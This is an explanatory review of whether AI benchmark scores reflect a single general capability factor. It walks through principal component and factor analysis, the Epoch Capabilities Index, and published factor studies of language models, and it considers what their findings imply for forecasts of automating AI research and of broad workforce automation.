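# Is there a general capability factor across AI systems, and what does it imply for automating research?

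## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Researchers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, science questions, the use of a computer's mouse and keyboard, and much else. Scores on different benchmarks tend to be correlated, so a model that does well on mathematics usually does well on code and general reasoning too. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, puts the median rank correlation between two benchmarks at 0.73, where 1 would mean that both place the models in exactly the same order. A single number per model can summarise much of this pattern, and that number could be interpreted as the model's general ability.

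Whether that reading is right matters for forecasts of how AI will affect work. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, developers have to improve many abilities separately, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve them all. AI has looked like both at different times. AlphaGo, a program from the 2010s, played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else, whereas early language models learned only to predict the next piece of text and beat specialised programs at a range of language tasks.

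The two worlds produce much the same table of scores, but they lead to different expectations about jobs. If one ability drives everything, a model good enough to do AI research should be good enough for most other skilled work, and machines should take over both at about the same time, allowing for differences in difficulty. If there are many abilities, the order in which machines take over jobs depends on where the models are weak and which jobs don't need the weak abilities. A model might run a research programme unaided and still be no use to an events company, or it might take over most office work while people still decide what to research.

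### Models as test takers

A benchmark is a set of tasks used to score a model. GPQA, for example, consists of PhD-level questions that are hard to answer with a web search, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Other benchmarks require the model to write a working program or complete a task on a computer desktop. These scores are easier to compare than to interpret. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score of 85% gives little idea of why the model failed the remaining items, or of how it will do on tasks unlike those in the test. Few benchmarks record what each item demands or how hard it is.

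To look for a general factor, researchers treat each model as a test taker and put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The methods come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) traces the approach to Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and to José Hernández-Orallo, who argued in 2017 for measuring artificial systems with the tools of psychology. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) applied the approach to 591 language models and twelve tests.

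The comparison with people is useful but has limits. A psychologist can normally assume that a test taker is a human adult who has not seen the questions. Prunty and colleagues warn that models' training text probably contains many standard cognitive tests, or close copies of them, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the models' scores in their study reflect intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skill already acquired. Models also do not resemble a random sample of a population, because a handful of companies make many of them, often by modifying an earlier one.

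### Correlation, positive manifold and general factor

Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose five models take a mathematics test and a coding test. If they finish in the same order on both, the rank correlation is 1. If the order on one test gives no clue to the order on the other, it is near 0, and if one order is the reverse of the other, it is −1. Epoch AI uses ranks rather than raw scores because benchmark scores flatten out once the best models have few questions left to get wrong.

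We can't tell what causes a correlation from the correlation alone. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will correlate strongly in a sample that runs from 2019 to 2025, even if models of the same age differ a good deal in what they do well.

When every test in a set correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Spearman found this pattern in people. Some of the correlations could have been negative, for example if skill with numbers came at the expense of skill with words.

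A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores across many tests. When the factor is strong, one number per model can predict most of that model's scores fairly well. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares a model's capability number to a chess player's strength rating, and a benchmark's difficulty number to the difficulty rating of a chess puzzle.

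Even with a positive manifold, one such number may not summarize the scores well. Mathematics tests might correlate strongly with one another, and so might writing tests, while the two groups correlate only weakly. Every correlation would still be positive, but a single number would not distinguish a model that is good at mathematics from one that is good at writing. The factor describes how scores vary across a particular collection of models and tests, and is not a component inside a model. A different collection could yield a different factor.

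### Capability profiles and jaggedness

A capability profile lists a system's level on each of several abilities, such as memory, planning and vision. Prunty and colleagues use the high jump to explain why a profile is more useful for prediction than a success rate alone. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres and no more, we can predict that they will fail at three. Knowing that they cleared 85% of their attempts doesn't support that prediction unless we also know how high the bar was each time. Their own profile covers 18 abilities and grades a task's demands on each from 0 to 5. Most adults could manage roughly level 1, and only a small minority could manage level 5. They set these levels by intuition about human populations, so the scale is rough. But without some reference to people, it is hard to say what would make a profile uneven, because there is no natural unit for comparing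 memory with eyesight.

Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI system's capabilities relative to human levels. The term goes back to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" because AI helped with some realistic tasks and worsened performance on others that looked similar. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, notes that models in 2024 could answer many PhD-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Developers may close any particular gap like this one. But Toner argues that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will shape what happens along the way, even if AI ends up better than people at everything.

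People use the word "jagged" for unevenness on two scales. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses it for small-scale unevenness, where a model answers one request correctly but gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) applies it to differences between broad mental abilities, and identifies long-term memory and visual reasoning as the weak points of that year's models. Small-scale unevenness makes a model hard to rely on, but gaps between whole abilities have a more direct effect on which jobs it could do. For example, a system with no lasting memory can't do a job that depends on remembering months of dealings with a client, however well it reasons.

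Strong evidence for a general factor does not rule out jaggedness, because the general factor comes from comparing models with one another, while jaggedness comes from comparing them with people. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, which is why *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* calls it "arguably quite objectionable" to put people and AI models on a single scale.

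### Full automation of AI research

AI research, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. Sources differ on what it includes. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, includes the design and manufacture of better hardware where it helps to improve AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of ideas, experiments and analysis, and counts safety and security research as part of it. The choice of definition affects any forecast, because a system that can invent and test algorithms by itself may still be far from able to run a chip factory.

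"Automation" is an even looser term. An AI system may speed up a researcher who still does the job, for instance by finding a reference or suggesting a line of code. It may take over some tasks, such as fixing bugs, while people decide what to build and check that it works. To replace people entirely, it must do every step. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) grades individual tasks on a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. The grades in between cover assistance, collaboration under close direction, and work that AI leads and a person approves. A laboratory could reach 5 on all its programming and still wait for a person to choose each experiment. Toner and colleagues apply "AI R&D automation" to any use of AI that accelerates the work, so automation in their sense can increase for years without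 becoming complete.

Full automation of AI research means that AI systems carry out the whole process of improving AI, with no step that needs a person. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its *Technical primer* of November 2026 that this is commonly called "recursive self-improvement".

That definition leaves out speed. Ajeya Cotra, writing in the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, proposes a test that includes it, which is whether the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and see its progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%. Cotra admits that the figure is arbitrary, but a specific figure makes a forecast testable. The same essay defines three milestones. "Adequacy" is the point at which machines can make some progress alone, however slowly. Farm machinery has not reached it, because although tractors and harvesters have raised yields enormously,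 output would fall to nothing if every farmer stopped work. "Parity" is the point at which losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people. "Supremacy" is the point at which human help only makes results worse, as in chess. The 25% test falls somewhat beyond parity. A system that had only just reached adequacy would satisfy the condition that no step needs a person, but it could still progress much more slowly than a rival company with human researchers.

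Automated AI research gets special attention because AI that improves AI could speed up its own progress. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces this argument to the 1960s and I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". AISI describes the same feedback loop but cautions that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Toner and colleagues expect that if progress did speed up, people would understand less of the research and have less time to react to its results.

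### Broad workforce automation

Broad workforce automation means that AI systems can do the jobs of a large, stated share of workers across many industries. Forecasters often don't state the share. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* predicts that AI will automate "a large share of the general workforce" before it can fully take over research and development, but gives no percentage. OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," is similarly imprecise. The commentator Dean Ball suggested that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 already met this definition, and Cotra disagreed in *Planned Obsolescence*. Such a dispute is hard to settle without an agreed measure of "most."

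Whether broad automation comes before the full automation of AI research can depend on the share of jobs that counts as broad. If the threshold is 1% of jobs, broad automation will very probably come first. A threshold of 100% includes the jobs of AI researchers, so broad automation cannot come first. The order may reverse somewhere in between, and forecasters who appear to contradict each other may just have different percentages in mind.

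The meaning of the percentage also depends on whether it counts tasks, desk jobs or all jobs. If AI could do half of the tasks in every job, each job would still need a person. Half of all desk jobs is far fewer than half of all jobs. Toner observes that definitions of AGI have drifted from everything a person can do to cognitive tasks alone, which excludes most of a plumber's work.

AI can do more than employers have it do. Firms may take years to reorganise around a new system, so employment figures can lag well behind capability. Research laboratories may show a similar lag. Cotra expects it to be hard to tell when AI first becomes barely adequate at AI research, because no company would hand its research over to systems that could only just do it.

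## How a general factor is computed from benchmark scores

Most searches for a general factor start with a table of models' benchmark scores and use principal component analysis to replace each model's many scores with a few weighted sums. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiled such a table for 39 models and 14 benchmarks, then narrowed it to five benchmarks and the 19 models that had scores on all five. Two of the five test mathematics, and the others test general knowledge, science and programming.

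### From the score table to the first component

The analyst first standardises each column by subtracting the benchmark's average from every score and dividing the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. If a benchmark has an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 points, a model that scored 75% gets +1. Without this step, a benchmark on which models range from 5% to 95% would influence the general factor far more than one on which they range from 40% to 50%.

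The next step is to compute the correlation matrix, a square table of the correlations between every pair of benchmarks. The diagonal entries are all 1 because each benchmark correlates perfectly with itself. Five benchmarks give ten separate correlations.

The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always give more variance. With two benchmarks correlated at 0.73, the best weights are equal, at about 0.71 each, and the sum has a variance of 1.73. The difference between the two scores, weighted in the same way, has a variance of 0.27. The two variances add up to 2 because each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1.

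These weighted sums are the principal components. A component's list of weights is an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and its variance is the matching eigenvalue. Multiplying an eigenvector by the matrix scales it by the eigenvalue without changing its direction. Each component after the first captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A table of K benchmarks has K components, whose eigenvalues add up to K, so the first component's share of the total variance is the first eigenvalue divided by K. In Krakauer's five-benchmark table, the first eigenvalue is 4.50, so the first component accounts for 90% of the variance.

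A loading measures how strongly a test is tied to a factor or component. Multiplying a benchmark's weight by the square root of the component's eigenvalue gives the benchmark's correlation with the component. Krakauer's weights run from 0.44 to 0.46, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.93 to 0.98. Some authors, including Krakauer, call the weights themselves loadings, so a benchmark with a "loading" of 0.45 may correlate almost perfectly with the component. Weights also shrink as benchmarks are added, because their squares must add up to 1. When Epoch AI analysed a larger set, the highest weight was only 0.30, for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond.

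To place a model on the general dimension, the analyst multiplies its standardised scores by the weights and adds them up.

### How the number of tests changes the share

The first component's share of variance depends on how many tests are in the table as well as on how closely they are related. Suppose that K tests all correlate with one another at r. No test differs from the rest, so the first component weights them equally, and its variance comes to 1 + (K − 1)r. Every other eigenvalue is 1 − r. The first component's share is then

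(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

| Correlation r | Tests K | First eigenvalue | Each other eigenvalue | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 4 | 3.19 | 0.27 | 80% |
| 0.73 | 12 | 9.03 | 0.27 | 75% |
| 0.30 | 4 | 1.90 | 0.70 | 48% |
| 0.30 | 12 | 4.30 | 0.70 | 36% |

As tests are added, the first component's share of the variance falls towards r. It can never be lower than 1/K, so even two unrelated tests give a first component with half of the variance. The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second, another common measure of how dominant the factor is, rises as tests are added. At a correlation of 0.73, it goes from about 12 with four tests to about 33 with twelve. The factor therefore looks weaker in the longer battery when measured by share but stronger when measured by ratio, although the tests are just as closely related in both batteries.

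Real correlations are never all equal, but putting their average into the formula still gives a minimum for the share. For seven models released between April and September 2024, Krakauer reports an average correlation of 0.73 across four benchmarks. The formula gives a minimum of 80%, which matches the reported share. Krakauer's four newest models have an average correlation of 0.43, which gives a minimum of 57%, and the reported share is 64%.

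Comparisons with people also need to account for the number of tests. Krakauer compares the 90% for AI models with the 40–60% typical of human test batteries. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation between human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. By the formula, twelve such tests would give a share of 50–54%, and five would give 56–60%. The shorter battery therefore explains only a small part of the gap. Most of it comes from the higher correlations between benchmarks, which average nearly 0.9 in the five-benchmark table.

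### Components and common factors

Scores on a benchmark vary partly for reasons that also affect other benchmarks, and partly for reasons specific to that benchmark, such as an unusual answer format or luck. Principal component analysis does not distinguish between these two sources of variance, but the common-factor model tries to separate them. In *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* (Kasper and Ünlü, 2013), a test score is the test's average, plus a loading multiplied by the factor, plus a remainder specific to that test.

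The remainders of different tests are uncorrelated by assumption, so two tests can correlate only through the factor. With a single factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings. If all the correlations equal r, each loading is the square root of r, and the factor accounts for a share r of each test's variance, however many tests there are. At a correlation of 0.73, the factor's share is 73% with either four or twelve tests. The first component's shares, 80% with four tests and 75% with twelve, are higher because they include some test-specific variance, which shrinks as tests are added. The difference is larger when correlations are weak. With four tests that correlate at 0.3, the first component's share is 48% and the factor's is 30%.

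One way to estimate the common-factor model is to replace each 1 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with an estimate of that test's common variance, and then find the eigenvalues as before. The model assumes that the factor produces the scores, whereas a component is a sum that the analyst calculates from them. A good fit does not prove the model's assumption.

When an analyst keeps two or more factors, the loadings are also ambiguous, because rotating the factors changes the loadings without changing how well they reproduce the correlations. For example, a set of mathematics and writing tests might yield a general factor and a second factor on which the two kinds of test load with opposite signs. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees can produce one factor that is mostly mathematics and another that is mostly writing. Calling one of the factors "general" is therefore partly a choice about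 how to describe the data.

Kasper and Ünlü simulated educational tests and found that principal component analysis, the simpler method, performed surprisingly well compared with true factor models. But when the simulated test takers' abilities were skewed, all the methods distorted the distribution of individual scores, even where they got the number of factors and the loadings about right. There is no reason to expect ability to be spread symmetrically across a collection of AI models, so estimates of the gaps between models are less trustworthy than the loadings.

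The methods so far are exploratory, meaning the analyst derives the factors from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst specifies beforehand which tests depend on which factors, then checks how well that structure reproduces the correlations. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied confirmatory factor analysis to more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, to separate real differences in capability from measurement noise.

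### How many factors to keep

Every table of K benchmarks yields K components, and most of them are noise. The oldest rule of thumb, usually named after the psychologist Henry Kaiser, keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component should carry more variance than a single test does. This rule keeps too many components, since eigenvalues always average 1 and some will exceed 1 even in a table of random numbers. It also doesn't measure how strong a factor is. If all the correlations are equal and positive, the rule keeps exactly one factor, whether the correlation is 0.9 or 0.05.

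A scree plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The analyst keeps the components before the bend where the steep drop gives way to a gentle slope, though two analysts may place the bend differently.

Parallel analysis replaces the fixed cut-off with a comparison to random data. In the version used by *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, the analyst generates 100 tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real one and computes the eigenvalues of each. The analyst keeps the first component if its eigenvalue exceeds the average of the random first eigenvalues, or their 95th percentile in a stricter version. The second is compared with the random second eigenvalues, and so on until one fails. *Risky Business*, a paper on the analysis of survey data, reports that comparisons of the three rules consistently favour this one. When Epoch AI applied it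 to benchmark scores, the first component was far larger than chance would produce and the second was borderline.

Even a factor that passes the test may reflect something other than ability. Kasper and Ünlü describe "difficulty factors", which can appear when test items are scored only as right or wrong. The maximum correlation between two such items depends on how hard each one is, so items of similar difficulty may cluster together, whatever they test. The problem is milder for benchmark scores because they are percentages, but benchmarks near their ceiling could still separate from those near their floor.

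### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a reasonably full table, which is hard to get when benchmarks go out of date within months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes another route. It assumes from the start that each model has a single level of capability, and estimates that level from whatever scores exist. The method, which Epoch AI set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, borrows from item response theory, a technique that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

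1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula traces an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, while much weaker models score near 0 and much stronger ones near 100%.

A benchmark's slope measures how quickly expected scores rise with a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML gives some information about a wider range of models.

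Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place the benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose that all slopes equal 1, and that an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark while a newer model scores 88%. The formula then puts the newer model 2 units above the old one. If the newer model scores 27% on a hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is 1 unit above the model's capability. A third model that scores 50% on the hard benchmark is therefore 3 units above the old model, even though the two have no benchmark in common. In practice the slopes also have to be estimated, which requires many such overlaps. The 2025 paper estimated 253 numbers from 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of its 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

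The scores alone don't fix a zero point or a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The paper sets both by giving the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2.65. The public index instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Its current version also gives a 90% interval for every model except these two, because the intervals describe positions relative to them.

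To test the fit, Epoch AI compared predicted scores with actual ones. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Dropping random sets of benchmarks barely changed the estimated pace of progress; the median was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. Changing the reference benchmark also made little difference. To look for gaming, Epoch AI compared benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they do not. Models' estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that chance could explain.

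These checks show that one number predicts most scores well. There are exceptions. Claude models, for example, do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one about identifying where photographs were taken. The checks don't show that capability has only one dimension, because the method assumes it does.

#### Distances on the scale

The order of models on the index is better supported than the distances between them. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" at 100 and at 140. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing comes from the assumed curve. On an S-curve with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% and going from 88% to 95% are each one unit of capability. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, the first gain would be about three times the second.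 In its paper, Epoch AI also fitted such a line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it matched the data about as well as the S-curve, so the scores don't determine which spacing is right.

The essay concedes that replacing one curve with another changes the broad picture little. It objects more seriously to the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine only how models rank, not how far apart they are. Newer benchmarks may separate models more sharply than older ones, and the method can correct for this through the slopes only if the assumed shape is right. If the shape is wrong, an apparent acceleration in the index could come partly from the benchmarks. The objection matters most for claims about changes of pace over several years, and much less for the claim that one model is more capable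 than another.

### Gaps and distortions in the score table

Missing scores affect both routes. In Krakauer's table, only 42% of the cells have a score, and coverage ranges from 77% for the general-knowledge test MMLU to 21% for the programming test SWE-bench Verified. Keeping only complete rows discards half of the models. Another option is to compute each correlation from the models that took both tests. Krakauer requires at least five, but with five models a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Each correlation also comes from a different group of models, and groups that took benchmarks from several periods tend to have a wide range of release dates, which inflates the correlations.

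A third option is imputation, or filling the gaps with estimates. For its principal component analysis, Epoch AI kept models with at least eight scores and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. Similarity depends on the scores that are present, so the estimates will tend to agree with the other benchmarks and may make the first component look stronger than it is. A fair parallel analysis would give the random tables the same gaps and fill them using the same method.

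The index doesn't require imputing missing scores, but it can still be biased if developers publish only the results that make a model look good. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and uses independent leaderboards to reduce this bias.

Saturation is another problem, because once most models score near 100% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely noise and correlate only weakly with other scores. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between the programming test HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU, and took it as a sign that programming and knowledge are nearly independent. But MMLU-Pro is recent, and the models tested on it may mostly score near the top of HumanEval, in which case the low correlation is weak evidence that the two abilities are independent.

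Scores near a benchmark's ceiling count for less on the index. With ARC-AGI's slope, one percentage point corresponds to about 0.2 index points at a score of 50% and about 1 point at 95%. But scores vary less near the ceiling, so by the index's noise formula, a score of 95% leaves capability only a little over twice as uncertain as a score of 50%. To avoid this, benchmark designers could include questions of every difficulty, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test of fixed length would then have few questions at each level, so its results would be noisier.

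A benchmark's true floor and ceiling may not be 0 and 100%. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25%, and no model can reliably earn full marks on questions with wrong answer keys. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The index rescales scores to correct for guessing and known errors. This matters for the S-curve because it changes which score counts as halfway. It doesn't affect principal component analysis if every score on a benchmark gets the same correction, because standardising removes any change of zero point or unit.

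One model can also produce several rows, because developers let users choose how long it reasons before answering. Treating each setting as a separate model would count nearly the same strengths and weaknesses several times and make the sample look larger than it is. Epoch AI merges the settings and takes the highest score on each benchmark. The merged row may combine scores that no single setting achieves. A model tested at six settings also has more chances of a lucky high score than a model tested at one.

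The general factor also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both in effect doubles its weight in the index, though the models have answered no new questions. Adding near-copies of a test likewise shifts a principal component towards that test. A table with ten programming benchmarks and one writing benchmark will produce a "general" factor that leans towards programming. The *ADELE technical blog* links conflicting reports of how many factors language models have to differences in the models and tests researchers chose.

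## What factor studies of AI models have found

Factor analyses of language models have found anywhere from one factor to eight, but the correlations they start from vary much less. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 across about 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair has at least five models in common. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in a different subject almost as well as on one in the same subject.

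Some of these correlations are based on only five models, and some are higher because the sample mixes old and new models. The benchmarks' correlations with the Epoch Capabilities Index range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These correlations with the index are also somewhat inflated, because Epoch AI computes it from the same benchmarks.

### Three abilities in 29 models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first factor analysis of language models. It used the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. The models came out between 2020 and early 2023 and had from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56.

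Burnell and colleagues chose the number of factors using the Hull method, which weighs the improvement in fit from each extra factor against the added complexity. This gave three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). The comprehension tasks include summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage. Language modelling means predicting the next piece of ordinary text. The reasoning factor covers mathematics problems and abstract patterns, but also TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness that one of the researchers had classified beforehand as a test of knowledge.

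Larger models did better on all three abilities, most clearly on comprehension, where the correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.70. Instruction tuning, extra training in following instructions, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). This is plausible because instruction tuning teaches a model to give useful replies rather than to continue a text in the most likely way.

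The evidence for exactly three factors is weak. The three-factor model scores 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives 0.90 as the conventional minimum. Two models, OpenAI's InstructGPT davinci models, also account for nearly four-fifths of the variance in the published reasoning scores. They score 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, and the next highest model scores 1.0. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, also found three factors, but it used the same 29 models, so it can't show whether the reasoning factor would appear without the two davinci models.

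### A general factor in 591 models

For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Looser filters, which left 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results. They chose twelve tests to cover four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects.

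Correlations between the tests averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.35 to 0.99, but the tests did not group into the four expected abilities. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but models with one and two factors both fitted the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac then tried a bifactor model, in which every test depends on a general factor and some tests also depend on a narrower factor uncorrelated with it. In the version that fitted, the general factor accounts for 66% of the variance, and a narrower factor links the knowledge tests with the reading and writing tests. The model also allows extra correlation within three pairs of very similar tests, such as European and US history, which correlate at 0.97. Because they reached this structure by adjusting the model to the data, its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

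Scores on the general factor correlate with parameter count at 0.54. They rise steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradually beyond 30 billion. For the knowledge and reading factor, the correlation is only 0.11, though the rank correlation is 0.42. Scores on that factor rise quickly among small models and then level off, which a linear correlation captures poorly.

### Predicting agents from simpler tests

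If a few dimensions summarise what models can do, they should also predict scores on tests that weren't used to find them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three for about 97%. The first component gave weight to every benchmark, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflected programming.

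Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much capability they gained from the same amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues could therefore place models from different developers, including those whose training details are secret, on a common scale.

Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-shaped curves that predict a model's score on another test from its three components. They fitted the curves to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones. One experiment used two benchmarks for agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. They held out the top tenth of models on each benchmark, including GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on one. The curves accurately predicted the held-out scores from tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and code, none of which involves acting as an agent. The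 programming test HumanEval carried a large weight in both predictions.

The same method worked for tasks such as three-digit subtraction, an ability that earlier research had described as appearing suddenly once models reached a certain size. The components gave better forecasts than training compute did. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024, and the curves were again accurate when they checked them that September on 20 newer models.

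These experiments support a strong general factor, but they also suggest that a single score misses useful information. Three components gave the best predictions in most of the experiments, even though the second and third explain only about 17% of the variance. The agent experiment tested predictions on very few held-out models, all from a period when agents were poor at realistic work.

### Eight skills from 44 tasks

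Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found the most factors, in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They tested 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks, from judging whether a film review is positive to answering graduate-level science questions, and averaged each score over three wordings of the instructions. They fitted common factors rather than principal components, and chose the number of factors by combining the eigenvalue-above-1 rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance.

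This gave eight factors, which two language models helped to name:

- general language understanding
- fine-grained entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias
- long-document comprehension
- truthful instruction following
- specialised question answering
- social and ethical judgment
- precision and faithfulness to a source
- graduate-level reasoning

Some of these factors are much better supported than others. Long-document comprehension has eight tasks with loadings of about 0.8 or more. The highest loading on social and ethical judgment is 0.38, so that factor accounts for only about 14% of the variance in the task it fits best. The general language understanding factor may partly reflect how easy its tasks are. It includes one test based on news sentences and another on legal contracts, and Maimon and colleagues suggest that these load on the same factor because both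 are relatively simple and models score highly on them.

All eight factors reappeared when Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models. Extracting six or seven factors merged some skills or lost them, and extracting nine or ten added redundant ones. These checks show that the eight-factor description is repeatable, but another description of the same data could be just as repeatable. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number of skills.

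Maimon and colleagues also compared the skills with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. For the 13 models with ratings, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation, about 0.86, which they attribute to a few tasks that resemble Arena conversations. Their best argument for separate skills is that an overall score hides differences between models. For example, two models with almost identical Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, had quite different strengths across the eight skills.

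### Studies from 2026

More recent studies have mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *One Capability or Many?* also kept one factor in its analysis of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks.

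Haznitrama and colleagues suspected that the benchmarks agree so well because they all test similar things. They built their own set of tests, NeuroCognition, from three that psychologists use on people:

- In Raven's matrices, the test taker works out the missing piece of a pattern.
- In the spatial working memory test, the test taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that are known to be empty.
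- In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the test taker has to discover a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes.

The language models can't remember a game between turns, so the researchers gave them the history of their moves. The tests therefore measure how well models use information more than how well they remember it.

Ten models took the tests, in text and image versions. Their overall NeuroCognition scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks, so even these elementary tests largely reflected the general factor. The image version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. Among the six models with ARC-AGI-2 scores, however, it correlated at 0.87 with that benchmark, which also tests abstract patterns. This could reflect a visual reasoning ability that the standard benchmarks miss, but ten models are too few to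 establish that, because a correlation of 0.09 in a sample of that size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

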